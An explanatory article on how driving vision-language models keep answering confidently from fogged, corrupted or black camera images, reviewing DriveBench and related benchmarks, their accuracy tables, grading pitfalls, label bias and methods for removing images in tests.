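# Confident answers from degraded or missing camera input in driving vision-language models

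## How a driving model turns camera images into answers

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text and produces text. Given a photograph of a junction and a question about it, a VLM can list the vehicles, read the traffic signal and recommend an action. Since about 2023, researchers have adapted VLMs to driving. They hope that general knowledge from training on web-scale data will help in rare road situations, and that people will find written answers easier to inspect than the numerical output of earlier driving software. Some of these models only answer questions, while others also plan the car's path.

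Fog, glare, dirt on the lens and lost frames can all degrade or cut off a car's camera input. When its image is foggy or black, a vision-language model (VLM) often keeps answering as specifically and confidently as before, and some of those answers are right. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) documented this with DriveBench, a set of driving questions put to models with clear, degraded and black images. Anyone testing another model for this failure needs to know how it turns camera images into text, because that determines what a test can reveal.

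### From pixels to tokens

DriveLM, a collection of questions and answers about road scenes, includes this question: what is the moving status of object c1, in the front camera, at position (920.0, 509.2)? The reference answer is "Going ahead". *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) identifies each object by a label, a camera name and the pixel coordinates of the centre of its bounding box, the rectangle that marks the object in the image. The image is 1,600 pixels wide and 900 high, so this object is slightly to the right of the centre and slightly below it.

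A language model represents short pieces of text, called tokens, as lists of numbers. To use an image, a VLM has to convert it into lists of the same kind. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the three components of Qwen3-VL, an open family of VLMs from Alibaba. A vision encoder turns small square patches of the image into numerical features. A small network, the merger, compresses each 2×2 block of features into one visual token in the format that the language model expects. The language model then processes visual and text tokens together. The earlier Qwen2.5-VL works the same way. Its image vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding (the list of numbers) of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes.

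The number of visual tokens depends only on the size of the image. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the formula for Qwen3-VL as height times width divided by 16 × 16 × 4, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. A full-size front-camera image becomes a grid of about 50 by 28, or 1,400 tokens, and six cameras yield about 8,400. The centre of object c1 is in the 29th column and 16th row. A black image of the same size also produces 1,400 tokens, but they contain different numbers.

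The question follows as text, including the coordinates. The model has to learn in training to match the characters "920.0, 509.2" to the right cell of the grid, because nothing in the input links them. When the image goes black, the text stays the same. It still names the front camera, gives a position near the middle of the frame and refers to a road user with a "moving status".

### Why the words keep coming

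From this sequence the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. For an input x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each factor comes from a distribution that sums to one whatever x contains, so a black image may shift the probabilities, but the model still produces a next word. Generation ends when the model produces an end-of-answer token or reaches a length limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 512 tokens. No step before then checks whether the visual tokens held enough evidence. The model abstains ("the image is black, so I cannot tell") only if training or the prompt has made those words likely enough. Otherwise, the answer can come from the language prior, meaning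 the probabilities the model assigns to answers based on the question and its training, without any image.

A black image is also a different input from no image. It still fills its 1,400 positions with tokens, and the one useful fact they carry is that the picture is black, which a model could learn to report. Deleting the image removes that cue. DriveBench's "text-only" condition uses black images, while *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) substitutes a blank input. Both count as no-image tests, but anyone reporting a result should state which version they ran.

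Many DriveBench answers state the chosen option first and then explain it. The explanation cannot have caused the choice, because the model generates it afterward, although both may depend on the same part of the image.

### Talking, planning, and talking beside the planner

When a VLM outputs only text, its advice to slow down doesn't change the car's speed unless a person or another program acts on it.

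A driving vision-language-action model (driving VLA) also outputs a trajectory, the sequence of future positions planned for its own car. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the general form as a = H(F(x)). The input x can include camera images, an instruction and the car's own speed and steering. F is the VLM, and H is an "action head" that converts the VLM's internal numbers into an action a. Some heads output the path as tokens, like text. DriveLM-Agent, the baseline model of Sima and colleagues, sorts waypoint coordinates into 256 bins and gives each bin its own token. Other heads calculate coordinates directly, choose among candidate paths, or refine random noise into a path.

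NVIDIA's Alpamayo models take the last approach. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, set out the sequence for the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5:

1. Images from several cameras, the ego history (the car's own recent motion) and a text prompt enter the VLM.
2. The VLM generates a passage of reasoning, the "Chain of Causation", which links a driving decision to its causes.
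3. A second network, the action expert, draws on the VLM's stored internal state for every token so far: images, ego history, prompt and reasoning.
4. In ten steps the action expert refines random noise into acceleration and curvature values, which the software converts into a trajectory.

The reasoning comes before the path and can influence it, but so can everything else in step 3. NVIDIA's larger Alpamayo 2 Super, from 2026, keeps the same split, with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and a 2-billion-parameter action expert. It also answers free-form questions about the scene.

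Other systems generate text separately from the planned path. *CoVLM-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CoVLM-Drive, a model that combines images from a car's camera and a roadside camera. Two small networks compute a driving command and six waypoints for the next three seconds. Their input is the average of the VLM's internal states at the image and prompt positions, which excludes any text the model generates. Learning to write rationales shaped the shared VLM during training, but at run time the path is the same whether or not the model writes one.

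DriveVLM has the opposite design. According to Hu and colleagues, its VLM produces a textual rationale or decision, and a conventional planner computes the trajectory. An invented pedestrian in DriveVLM's text could therefore reach the planner, while in CoVLM-Drive it would stay in the text. In Alpamayo it might change the path a lot, a little or not at all, and the architecture alone is not enough to tell which. A tester should establish which of these designs a model uses before drawing conclusions about driving from a black-image result.

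### The questions and the data behind them

Driving benchmarks mostly sort their questions by stage of the driving task. *Perception* questions are about what is in the scene now, such as the moving status of object c1. *Prediction* questions are about what other road users will do, such as whether c1 will be in the path of the ego vehicle, the car that carries the cameras. *Planning* questions are about safe or dangerous actions, such as which moves could lead to a collision with c1. *Behaviour* questions are about the ego vehicle's next steering and speed. DriveLM divides steering into five levels from sharp left to sharp right, and speed into five levels from slow to fast.

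The question format varies too. Of the 1,261 questions in DriveBench's main set, the 200 behaviour questions are multiple choice, the 61 prediction and 600 planning questions require free-text answers, and the 400 perception questions use both formats. For c1, the options would be turning left, going ahead and turning right. Gangisetty and colleagues use yes/no questions from the driver's point of view, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. Multiple-choice and yes/no answers are easy to score. Free-text answers give more detail about what the model supposedly detected, but a person or another model has to grade them.

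Three datasets lie under most of this work.

- **nuScenes.** Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, released 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser range sensor). Annotators labelled the objects in two frames per second, and about 19% of those frames show rain and 12% night.
- **DriveLM.** Sima and colleagues added questions and answers to 4,871 nuScenes frames, about 91 per frame, and built a second set in the CARLA driving simulator. Rules generated some of the nuScenes perception answers from existing labels, and people with driving experience wrote most of the rest.
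- **BDD100K.** Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, collected 100,000 dashcam videos of 40 seconds from drivers in the United States. For one frame in each video they supply object labels and tags for weather, type of scene and time of day.

These labels stay the same when a tester blackens the image. The reference answer for c1 is still "Going ahead" because it describes the road on the day of recording, regardless of what the model received.

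### What a good answer looks like

| Front-camera image | Good answer about c1 | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Going ahead", with a cue that is really in the picture, such as a car facing away in its lane with no indicator lit | "Turning left", or the right option with an invented cue |
| Fogged | A qualified answer if the outline is still readable; an abstention if it is not | A flat answer that cites details hidden by the fog |
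| Black | An abstention that names the missing image | "Going ahead", although it matches the reference |

Even a clear single frame shows no motion, so the model has to infer movement from orientation, lane position and lights. Xie and colleagues removed questions that relied heavily on several frames, and favoured ones that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could answer from a single image. Without such a filter, when a model gets a question wrong, a tester cannot tell whether it failed to use the image or whether no single image could have answered the question.

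Answers about the fogged image are the hardest to grade. DriveBench makes its fog by blending computer-generated noise over the original image, which can leave a large nearby car recognizable but hide a distant one. "Probably going ahead; the outline faces away, but I cannot see its lights" would be a good answer for the nearby car but an unsupported one for the distant car. The tester therefore needs a person to judge whether the object is still visible in the fogged image, without seeing the clear one.

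The right response to a black image is to say that it doesn't show the answer, but the test has to allow that response. DriveBench's three options for moving status do not include "cannot tell". Its standing instructions describe the input as up to six camera images and require the model to select an option and explain the choice, so a model that abstains departs from the instructions. Some models still abstained when the question mentioned the fault, replying that they could not determine an object's moving status because of the "camera crash", DriveBench's name for a camera that delivers only black frames.

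### Correct, grounded, faithful

An incorrect answer disagrees with the facts of the scene, but it may still be based on the image. Xie and colleagues show GPT-4o choosing "Turn left" for a pedestrian who was crossing towards the left side of the picture. The model had detected the movement but described it relative to the frame, when the question concerned the pedestrian's own course. Testers find this kind of interpretation error by comparing answers with labels.

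A correct answer can pass that comparison without *visual grounding*, the dependence of an answer on what the supplied image shows. Yang and colleagues count an answer as understanding only if it depends on the images. In one DriveBench example, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL was asked about a car in the rear camera and chose "Going ahead" both with a clear image and with a black one. Its explanation for the black image described the object as being in the centre of the picture and showing no visible sign of turning. Even with the clear image, its explanation placed the car in the lane ahead of the ego vehicle, although the question named the rear camera.

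A tester can check whether a model's answers depend on the image by asking the same question with different images. If the model gives the same answer for a clear image and a black one, that single match is weak evidence that it ignored the clear image, since it may have read the clear image properly and guessed only on the black one. The answer for the black image has no visual support in either case.

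The remaining fault concerns *faithfulness*, or how well a stated reason reflects what produced the action. Suppose a driving VLA outputs "slowing for the pedestrian" with a slowing trajectory. The pedestrian may be real and slowing may be correct, but the trajectory could have come from the ego history, which showed the car already braking. Training can make the stated reason and the trajectory agree; *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first model of the family, describes using reinforcement learning to do this. Agreement doesn't establish faithfulness, because both outputs can follow from the same input without either causing the other.

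Some evidence suggests that a model's reasoning text and its trajectory depend partly on different parts of the network. Kim and colleagues estimated how much each internal unit of Alpamayo 1.5's VLM matters to each output. The two rankings largely agreed through layer 21 of 36 and diverged after that. In the late layers, the text depended mainly on other text, while the trajectory also depended on images and ego history. When they removed units according to their importance for the text alone, the reasoning text stayed intact but the predicted path got worse. This was a compression study and does not show that any particular explanation was false, but it does mean that intact reasoning text is poor evidence that the driving is intact.

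An explanation can be faithful without being grounded in the camera image. If a model invents a pedestrian from a black image and writes that it is braking for the pedestrian, the explanation is faithful as long as that sentence causes the braking, even though the pedestrian doesn't exist.

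## The basic test: clean, corrupted and black images compared

DriveBench compares the answers a model gives when shown clear, degraded and black images. It was one of the first such tests for driving. Xie and colleagues released it in January 2025 and published a revised paper at ICCV 2025, a computer vision conference. The figures here come from the ICCV paper and its supplement unless stated otherwise.

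### Setting up the comparison

DriveBench uses 200 moments from nuScenes, each with images from six cameras. The 1,200 clear images and 15 degraded copies of each make up its 19,200 frames. Every model answers the 1,261 questions of the main set in 17 settings: clear images, 15 corruptions and fully black images. The reported total of 20,498 question-answer pairs also includes 19,237 questions that mention the corruption or ask about it. These are for a separate experiment that tests whether models notice the corruption.

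The 12 models are GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose VLMs and two driving models, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins. All date from 2024 or earlier, so the results show what the failure looks like but not how common it is in late-2026 models. By default, each model received one frame per camera, or a single image if the question concerned only one camera. Xie and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token, to 0.2, a low setting at which answers can still vary a little between runs.

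To run the comparison on another model, a tester can follow these steps:

1. Fix the questions, the prompt, the sampling settings and the image size.
2. Ask every question with the clear image, and do this twice. The difference between the two runs shows how much accuracy moves by chance.
3. Ask again with each corruption, and keep the degraded images.
4. Ask again with the image removed, and record how it was removed.
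5. Sort every reply as a right option, a wrong option, an abstention or an unusable reply.
6. Compare the settings question by question, as well as by their averages.

The repeat run, the sorting and the question-by-question comparison go beyond what Xie and colleagues report, but their results show why a tester needs all three.

### Making the degraded images

Xie and colleagues group the 15 corruptions into five families and produce all of them with image-processing software.

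| Family | Corruption and how the software makes it |
|---|---|
| Weather and lighting | **Brightness:** raises pixel values. **Dark:** lowers them and adds sensor noise. **Snow:** blends in blurred random specks. **Fog:** blends in a cloud-like noise layer. **Rain:** adds blurred streaks. |
| External disturbance | **Water splash:** overlays transparent droplets, then blurs. **Lens obstacle:** blurs randomly placed ellipses. |
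| Sensor failure | **Camera crash:** turns the frames of particular cameras black. **Frame lost:** turns random frames black. **Saturate:** strengthens or weakens colours. |
| Motion | **Motion blur:** smears the image in one direction. **Zoom blur:** smears it outward from a point. |
| Data transmission | **Bit error:** scrambles random bits. **Colour quantization:** reduces the number of colours. **H.265 compression:** adds heavy video-compression artefacts. |

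Many of these have an adjustable severity. The supplement doesn't list the levels, so anyone repeating the test has to take them from the released code. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, give formulas and ranges for their own four corruptions. Their fog changes each pixel to

I′ = (1 − α)I + 255αM

where I is the original brightness from 0 to 255, M is a smooth noise pattern between 0 and 1, and α is the opacity, which the software draws at random between 0.4 and 0.8. Where the fog is even, the contrast between a car and the road behind it shrinks to 1 − α of its original value. A difference of 50 brightness levels becomes 30 in the thinnest fog and 10 in the thickest. Two images with the label "fog" can therefore differ a lot in what they still show.

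The camera crash and frame lost corruptions turn only some frames black, so a question about the rear camera may still come with an intact rear image. A tester should also record whether the camera named in the question failed.

### Half the models held up and half fell

The clearest results come from the 200 multiple-choice perception questions, which ask whether an object is going ahead, turning left or turning right. The table uses figures from the supplement to show the percentage of these questions that each of the 12 models answered correctly.

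| | Clear | Fog | Frame lost | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 61.0 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 59.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Dolphins | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0 | 46.5 | 29.5 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 44.0 | 26.5 | 34.5 |
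| Oryx | 51.0 | 52.5 | 29.0 | 19.0 |
| InternVL2 | 56.5 | 59.5 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 59.5 | 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| People (15 questions) | 93.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | not tested |

In the supplement, Xie and colleagues write that most models lose no accuracy under corruption or even with black images. But in their table, black images changed accuracy by 2.5 points or less for only six of the twelve models, and the other six fell by 17 to 37 points. The corresponding table in the main paper covers seven models and omits InternVL2 and Oryx, which fell by 33 and 32 points.

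Accuracy held up in six models, for different reasons. Both LLaVA-1.5 models chose "Going ahead" every time, which is the right answer to half the questions. Dolphins had almost no correct answers even with clear images. GPT-4o, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B scored only 6.5 to 9 points higher with clear images than a model that always answers "Going ahead". With 200 questions, the margin of error on each score is about 7 points either way.

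GPT-4o's score changed from 59.0% to 59.5%, or from 118 right answers to 119, so the image added nothing measurable to its accuracy on these questions. The model may still have answered individual questions differently in the two settings. Given those totals, it could have got anywhere from 37 to 118 questions right in both, and finding the actual number would require a question-by-question comparison.

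A model's score also can't fall much if the model is already guessing with clear images. Xie and colleagues put random guessing on the behaviour questions at about 25%, and GPT-4o scored 25.5% with clear images and 24.0% with black ones. Qwen2-VL-72B lost 36.5 points on perception with black images, but its behaviour score rose 13.5 points, from 23.0% to 36.5%.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model, scored each free-text answer out of 100. Without the image, GPT-4o's average fell from 51.3 to 49.1 on prediction and from 75.8 to 73.2 on planning, which is 96% to 97% of its scores with the image. The January 2025 version of the paper summarized this as about 95%. The ICCV version omits that sentence but still reports the scores.

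Other models' scores fell sharply on prediction. Qwen2-VL-72B dropped from 49.4 to 5.6, DriveLM-Agent from 44.3 to 4.7, and Phi-3.5 from 45.1 to 4.9, even though Phi-3.5 had held steady on multiple choice. There are only 61 prediction questions, but the small sample alone can't explain drops this large. On planning, DriveLM-Agent lost only 3.5 points. A claim that a model "passes" the black-image test therefore means little unless it specifies the task and question format.

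Some of DriveBench's published figures conflict. In the main paper, Phi-3's combined perception score rises from 22.9 to 28.3 when the images are black. The second figure looks like a copying error, because the separate scores in the supplement average 21.5 and Phi-3.5, in the next row, has exactly the same score, 28.26. LLaVA-NeXT's behaviour accuracy falls from 33.5% to 24.0% in the main paper but from 23.0% to 15.0% in the supplement. The perception accuracies for the models in the main paper's table are the same in both.

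### How people did

To check whether the corruptions hid anything, Xie and colleagues also gave people multiple-choice questions from 15 of the 200 moments. On perception, people got 93.3% right with clear images and averaged 60.9% across the 15 corruptions. GPT-4o averaged 56.7% under the same corruptions, only 2.3 points below its score with clear images. People did worst under fog, with 5 of 15 right, and best under brightness, snow, rain, motion blur and camera crash, with 12 of 15 right for each. The camera-crash result suggests that the view needed to answer was often still available.

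This is good evidence that fog and several other corruptions removed information people need. The measure is rough because one answer changes the result by 6.7 points and the supplement doesn't give the number of participants.

The gap between people and models also partly reflects how each answers when the object isn't visible. A person who picks one of three options at random is right about a third of the time, while a model that defaults to "Going ahead" is right half the time. The model would appear more robust to fog even if it got no more information from the image than the person did.

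### Refusal, wrong format or bad guess

Phi-3 fell from 54.5% to 17.5% and Qwen2-VL-72B from 60.0% to 23.5%. They may have declined to answer, replied in a form that the scoring software couldn't match to an option, or chosen wrong options. Only declining would be good behaviour in a car. Xie and colleagues don't report how many replies fell into each group, but their supplement contains some clues.

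Qwen2-VL-72B stayed above 55% under 13 of the 15 corruptions and dropped only under camera crash (39.0%) and frame lost (29.5%), the two corruptions that turn frames black. Phi-3 also fell furthest under those two, with smaller drops in the dark (to 33.0%) and under bit errors (to 36.0%). So the black frames did change these models' replies.

A model choosing at random among three options would get about 67 of the 200 questions right, but Qwen2-VL-72B got 47 and Phi-3 got 35. A model that always picked one of the two turns at random would get about 50, so this kind of guessing could explain Qwen2-VL-72B's score. It would rarely produce a score as low as Phi-3's, which suggests that many of Phi-3's replies matched no option.

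The model grader's scores for the same replies support the same conclusion. The grader was supposed to give 50 of its 100 points for the right option, so Phi-3's 37-point loss in accuracy should have lowered its score by about 18 points. Its score fell by only 3. InternVL2's score rose from 46.6 to 52.5, while its accuracy fell by 33 points. The grader may have accepted answers that the option-matching software rejected. Qwen2-VL-72B's score fell by about as much as expected, which is consistent with either wrong options or abstentions. But the grader was erratic. It gave Oryx a total of 18.0 points with clear images, although Oryx's right answers alone should have earned 25.5.

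Phi-3's drop therefore seems to be at least partly a format problem, and the cause of Qwen2-VL-72B's drop is still unknown. The data don't support citing either drop as evidence of caution or of failure.

A newer test, *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), includes "Abstain" among the allowed answers. With the images removed, Gemma-4-12B, an open Google model, abstained on 2,884 of 2,991 questions that the images would have answered. Its accuracy fell to 3.31%, which would be the lowest black-image score in the table above, but abstaining was the right response. The exception was a small group of questions about "temporal recovery", where the model still got 51.72% right without the images.

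Evaluations also need to count empty replies separately from abstentions. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which covers general questions rather than driving, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply in 78.9% of cases without the image and 38.4% with it. That left only 805 usable pairs for comparing the two settings, and they were not a random sample.

Leaving out unusable replies can make a model look better than it is. Gangisetty and colleagues exclude from their accuracy figures any reply that they can't resolve to yes or no. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) objects to a similar practice in tests of planned paths, where evaluators drop a sample from the error and collision rates when the model produces no valid path. Suppose a model gives no usable answer to 160 of 200 black-image questions and gets 24 of the other 40 right. Its accuracy is 60% if the tester leaves out the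 160 and 12% if they count as wrong. Reporting the counts (24 right, 16 wrong, 160 unanswered) avoids the problem.

### What the models wrote

In one scene with lost frames, Xie and colleagues asked four models to list the important objects. GPT-4o listed only objects visible in the remaining images. LLaVA-NeXT's list included a fire hydrant, a stop sign and a traffic light, and DriveLM-Agent's included two white sedans behind the car and a red light ahead. According to Xie and colleagues, both models tended to invent objects that the supplied images didn't show.

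With water on the lens, the answers became generic. Most of the models listed traffic signals and pedestrians, although neither was visible. The reference answer for that scene mentions a red light ahead and a person riding a bike, so these answers were partly correct by chance. A comparison with the reference answer would count them in the models' favour even though the image didn't support them.

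Some explanations appear to come from the question itself. In one example, bit errors had completely destroyed the part of the image containing the object the question asked about. GPT-4o still answered correctly that the object was going ahead, and explained that it was slightly right of centre and aligned with the road. The question gave the object's horizontal position as 0.5443 of the image width, which is slightly right of centre. Nothing in the question or the damaged image supported the claim that the object was aligned with the road.

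Qwen2-VL-72B did something similar when asked to suggest an action for an object in the rear-left camera. With the clear image, it mistook a motorcycle for a nearby stop sign. With the black image, it wrote that the object was "likely a pedestrian or a stationary object on the road" and recommended slowing down or stopping. It qualified its guess with "likely" but never mentioned that the image was black.

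Motion blur produced a different kind of error, in which the model used the image but misread the blur as a sign of speed. GPT-4o said the car was driving fast when asked about its behaviour in a blurred image, and Xie and colleagues report that the model tended to say this under motion blur. Software had added the blur to a still photograph, so the blur contained no information about speed. In the printed example, "driving fast" also matched the label, and the answer scored 100 out of 100. A black-image test would miss this error because a black image has no blur to misread.

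GPT-4o also gave some well-grounded answers. In a darkened scene, it identified the low light, a bus and a pedestrian, and advised checking that the headlights were on.

### Choosing how to remove the image

How a tester removes the image can affect the result more than the choice of model does. Xie and colleagues tried two methods with DriveLM-Agent on perception questions from the original DriveLM data, where "Going ahead" is by far the most common answer. The model scored 95.56% with clear images, 64.91% with black images (every pixel set to zero), and 90.72% with the visual features set to zero instead. The black-image score suggests that the model depends heavily on the image, while the zeroed-feature score suggests that it hardly needs it.

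A likely reason is that the features of a black image aren't zero and may push the model away from its usual answer, while zeroed features don't disturb the language prior. The gap was smaller on behaviour questions: 58.82% with clear images, 28.16% with black ones and 35.91% with zeroed features.

| Method | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Black frame | How the model responds when a camera delivers only black | The model may recognize the fault, or take the picture for night |
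| Blank frame in another colour | Whether the result depends on the frame being black | Few real camera faults look like this |
| No attachment | How much the model can answer from the text | The model may behave oddly without an image |
| Zeroed features | What the language model produces without any visual signal | Requires access to the model's internals, and no camera fault produces it |
| Separate language model | How easy the questions are to guess | Reveals nothing about the model under test |

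A black frame is the natural choice for testing claims about camera failure in a car because a failed camera may deliver one. But a black frame can also look like a dark scene. When asked whether to turn on the headlights, a model might answer yes because the picture is dark. A white or grey frame helps to separate that effect from guessing.

Leaving out the image is the easiest method, but the results then depend heavily on the prompt. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions about driving in different regions, uses a prompt which states that there is no image and that the model should answer from general knowledge. This measures how much a model can guess, but not whether it would have detected the missing image without being told. If the prompt still refers to images, as DriveBench's does, the model's response can show whether it detects that they are missing.

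A VLM without an image also behaves differently from an ordinary language model. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared LLaVA with Vicuna, the language model inside it, on exam questions that need no image. LLaVA was less accurate, and its confidence matched its accuracy much less closely. A tester should therefore use a model trained only on text to find out how easy the questions are to guess. *SAW-Bench* (2026) calls this baseline a "Blind LLM" and gives it the question, the instructions and the answer options.

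None of these methods removes clues from the question. Xie and colleagues replaced the coordinates with a red box drawn on the image, which disappears when the image is blacked out. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on black images was 56.5% with the coordinates and 50.0% with the box, the same score it would get by always answering "Going ahead". Adding two earlier frames raised its accuracy on clear images from 59.0% to 61.0%, and it still got 51.5% right when all the frames were black.

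### Other questions and newer models

There seems to be no published rerun of DriveBench on models from 2026. Related tests show that the effect of blacking out the images depends heavily on the questions. Xie and colleagues ran a small check on BDD-OIA, a dataset about which actions a driver can take. With black images, three of the four models scored 15.44, probably because they all gave the same fixed answer. One of them, Phi-3.5, had scored 29.09 with clear images, so it lost almost half its score, although it lost nothing on DriveBench's perception questions.

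*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions built to require the image, and open models had negligible accuracy without it. In *GeoDrive-Bench*, the three stronger models lost 11 to 17 points without the image and 1 to 4 with a blurred one, while LLaVA-1.6-7B stayed within about two points in every condition. LLaVA-1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT, which lost 20.5 points in DriveBench with black images, so even models from the same family can drop sharply in one no-image test and barely change in another.

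The closest thing to an update among driving-specific tests is a November 2026 test by Gangisetty and colleagues. They tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 26,788 yes/no question-answer pairs and found that the models still made confident driving decisions with a blank input.

Mammen and colleagues tested newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B, on degraded images. On questions from French driving theory tests, Qwen3.5-9B scored 55.8% with clear images and between 53.8% and 56.4% with glare, fog, blur or a partly blocked lens. On questions about objects in nuScenes scenes, glare alone cut its accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%, a drop that testing with only the theory questions would have missed.

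## Questions that can be guessed and graders that reward the guess

If one answer is right most of the time, a model can score well on a driving test without using the camera. DriveLM's behaviour questions ask how the ego vehicle will steer and how fast it will go. It goes straight in 628 of the 799 validation items (78.6%). Xie and colleagues warn that a model could score above 70% by always choosing "going straight".

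### What a constant guess scores

A model that always gives the same answer scores whatever share of the items has that answer. On steering alone, "going straight" scores 78.6% on DriveLM's mix, while any constant answer scores 25% on a set in which four options are equally common. Picking at random among four options scores 25% on both sets, so random guessing is the wrong baseline for an unbalanced one. A better measure compares a model's accuracy a with the score g of the best constant guess:

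(a − g) / (1 − g)

Accuracy can be rescaled so that a model that only matches the constant guess scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. On this scale, an accuracy of 80% becomes 0.07 on DriveLM's steering mix and 0.73 on the balanced set.

The 78.6% covers only the steering half of each behaviour answer, because the options combine steering with speed. The most common combination in the validation items, going straight and driving fast, accounts for 189 of 799, or 24%. DriveLM-Agent, which was fine-tuned on DriveLM, scored only 58.82% on behaviour questions with clear images. Looking for "going straight" among the options would therefore probably score much less than 78.6%.

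Label bias distorts scores more in the original perception questions. DriveLM-Agent scored over 95% on them, where Xie and colleagues put random guessing at 27.55%, but it did nearly as well with its visual features set to zero. "Going ahead" dominates both the training and the validation items, so a fine-tuned model learns to give that answer and scores well on validation by doing so. BDD-X, an older set of driving descriptions, is similarly imbalanced because most of its actions are stopping or driving forward.

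DriveBench resamples the questions to reduce the bias, but "going ahead" is still the answer to half of its perception questions, and the car goes straight in about 56% of its behaviour answers. Xie and colleagues left these answers the most frequent because they are more common on real roads. That makes sense for estimating how often a model will be right in traffic, but it makes guessing harder to detect. One remedy is to calculate accuracy separately for each correct answer and average the results. The LLaVA-1.5 models, which always chose "going ahead", would then score 100% on questions with that answer and 0% on those with the other two answers, for an average of 33% instead of 50%.

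### Clues in the question

Balancing the answers prevents only the simplest kind of guessing. A DriveLM question also names a camera and gives pixel coordinates, and both can hint at the answer. For example, an object near the centre of the front camera's image is often a vehicle going ahead in the same lane.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, 50 with the answer "going ahead" and 50 with the answer "turning". Half the questions concern the front camera and half a side camera. If "going ahead" is right for 40 of the front-camera questions and "turning" is right for 40 of the side-camera questions, a model that uses only the camera name gets 80% right. A constant guess gets 50%. In general, the best score available from a clue c is

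G = Σ P(c) × max P(y | c)

where P(c) is the share of questions with that clue, and max P(y | c) is the share of those questions that have the most common answer.

Xie and colleagues plotted Qwen2-VL-7B's answers to black images by camera and position, and suggest that the model guessed from these cues in the question text. When every image is black, the answers can differ only because of the question text and a little sampling noise. The model got only 13 fewer answers right out of 200 when a red box replaced the coordinates, so the coordinates may have helped, but not by much. A model fine-tuned on thousands of DriveLM questions has more chances to learn such patterns.

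Testers can measure the problem by training a simple text classifier on some of the questions, without images, and scoring it on the rest. If the classifier beats the constant guess, the wording contains clues to the answers. Testers can then balance the answers within each camera and each part of the frame.

Pairing questions is a stronger fix. The tester finds two frames with an object at nearly the same position, going ahead in one and turning in the other, and asks an identical question about both. A model that ignores the image and gives the same answer both times gets exactly one right, so it scores zero if the tester gives credit only when both answers are right.

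### Items chosen because GPT-4o got them right

Xie and colleagues favoured items that GPT-4o could answer from a single frame. In the January 2025 version of their paper, they reason that a correct answer indicates there was enough visual evidence. The ICCV version describes only the removal of hard cases.

A correct answer is weak evidence that an item can be answered from the picture when the model often guesses correctly. Suppose GPT-4o can read the answer from the picture in 20 of 100 candidate items and guesses correctly on half of the other 80. A filter that keeps every item GPT-4o answers correctly would keep 60 items, 40 of which it guessed.

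The filter also skews the test toward common answers. The four excluded cases that Xie and colleagues print all show turning vehicles. GPT-4o answered "going ahead" for three of them, including a black sedan with its turn signal on. Turn signals are small in the image, but drivers rely on them, and a test without such cases can't measure whether a newer model has learned to read them.

Choosing items that GPT-4o answers correctly with the image should raise its clear-image score more than its black-image score, so the selection doesn't undermine the finding that it scored about the same with both. It does make comparisons between GPT-4o and other models less fair. Xie and colleagues reduced this unfairness by keeping some items that GPT-4o got wrong and people could answer. A cleaner method is to have people decide whether each item can be answered from the single frame alone, before any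 model has tried it.

### Yes/no questions in pairs

Gangisetty and colleagues designed their yes/no test with several of these problems in mind. They used 520 images: 248 original BDD100K frames (108 for questions about bad weather and 140 for questions about junctions), 72 edited BDD100K frames and 200 front-camera frames from nuScenes. The 26,788 question-answer pairs include two paraphrases and one negated version of each question.

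Software derived the correct answers from existing labels, and nobody labelled the questions by hand. Some answers came directly from one label, such as the state of a traffic light, and others came from fixed rules that combine several labels. This makes the answers reproducible, but it also means the correct answer to "should the driver turn on the headlights?" is whatever the rule gives.

The six models date from 2024 or 2025. The table gives their results on the weather questions, in percent. The second and third columns split accuracy by whether the right answer is yes or no.

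| Model | Overall | Right answer yes | Right answer no | Answers changed by weather edit | Negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 76.0 | 46.5 | 13.4 | 36.6 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 43.8 | 85.8 | 28.1 | 43.2 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 39.3 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 34.2 | 73.4 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 85.8 | 67.4 | 27.9 | 52.2 |
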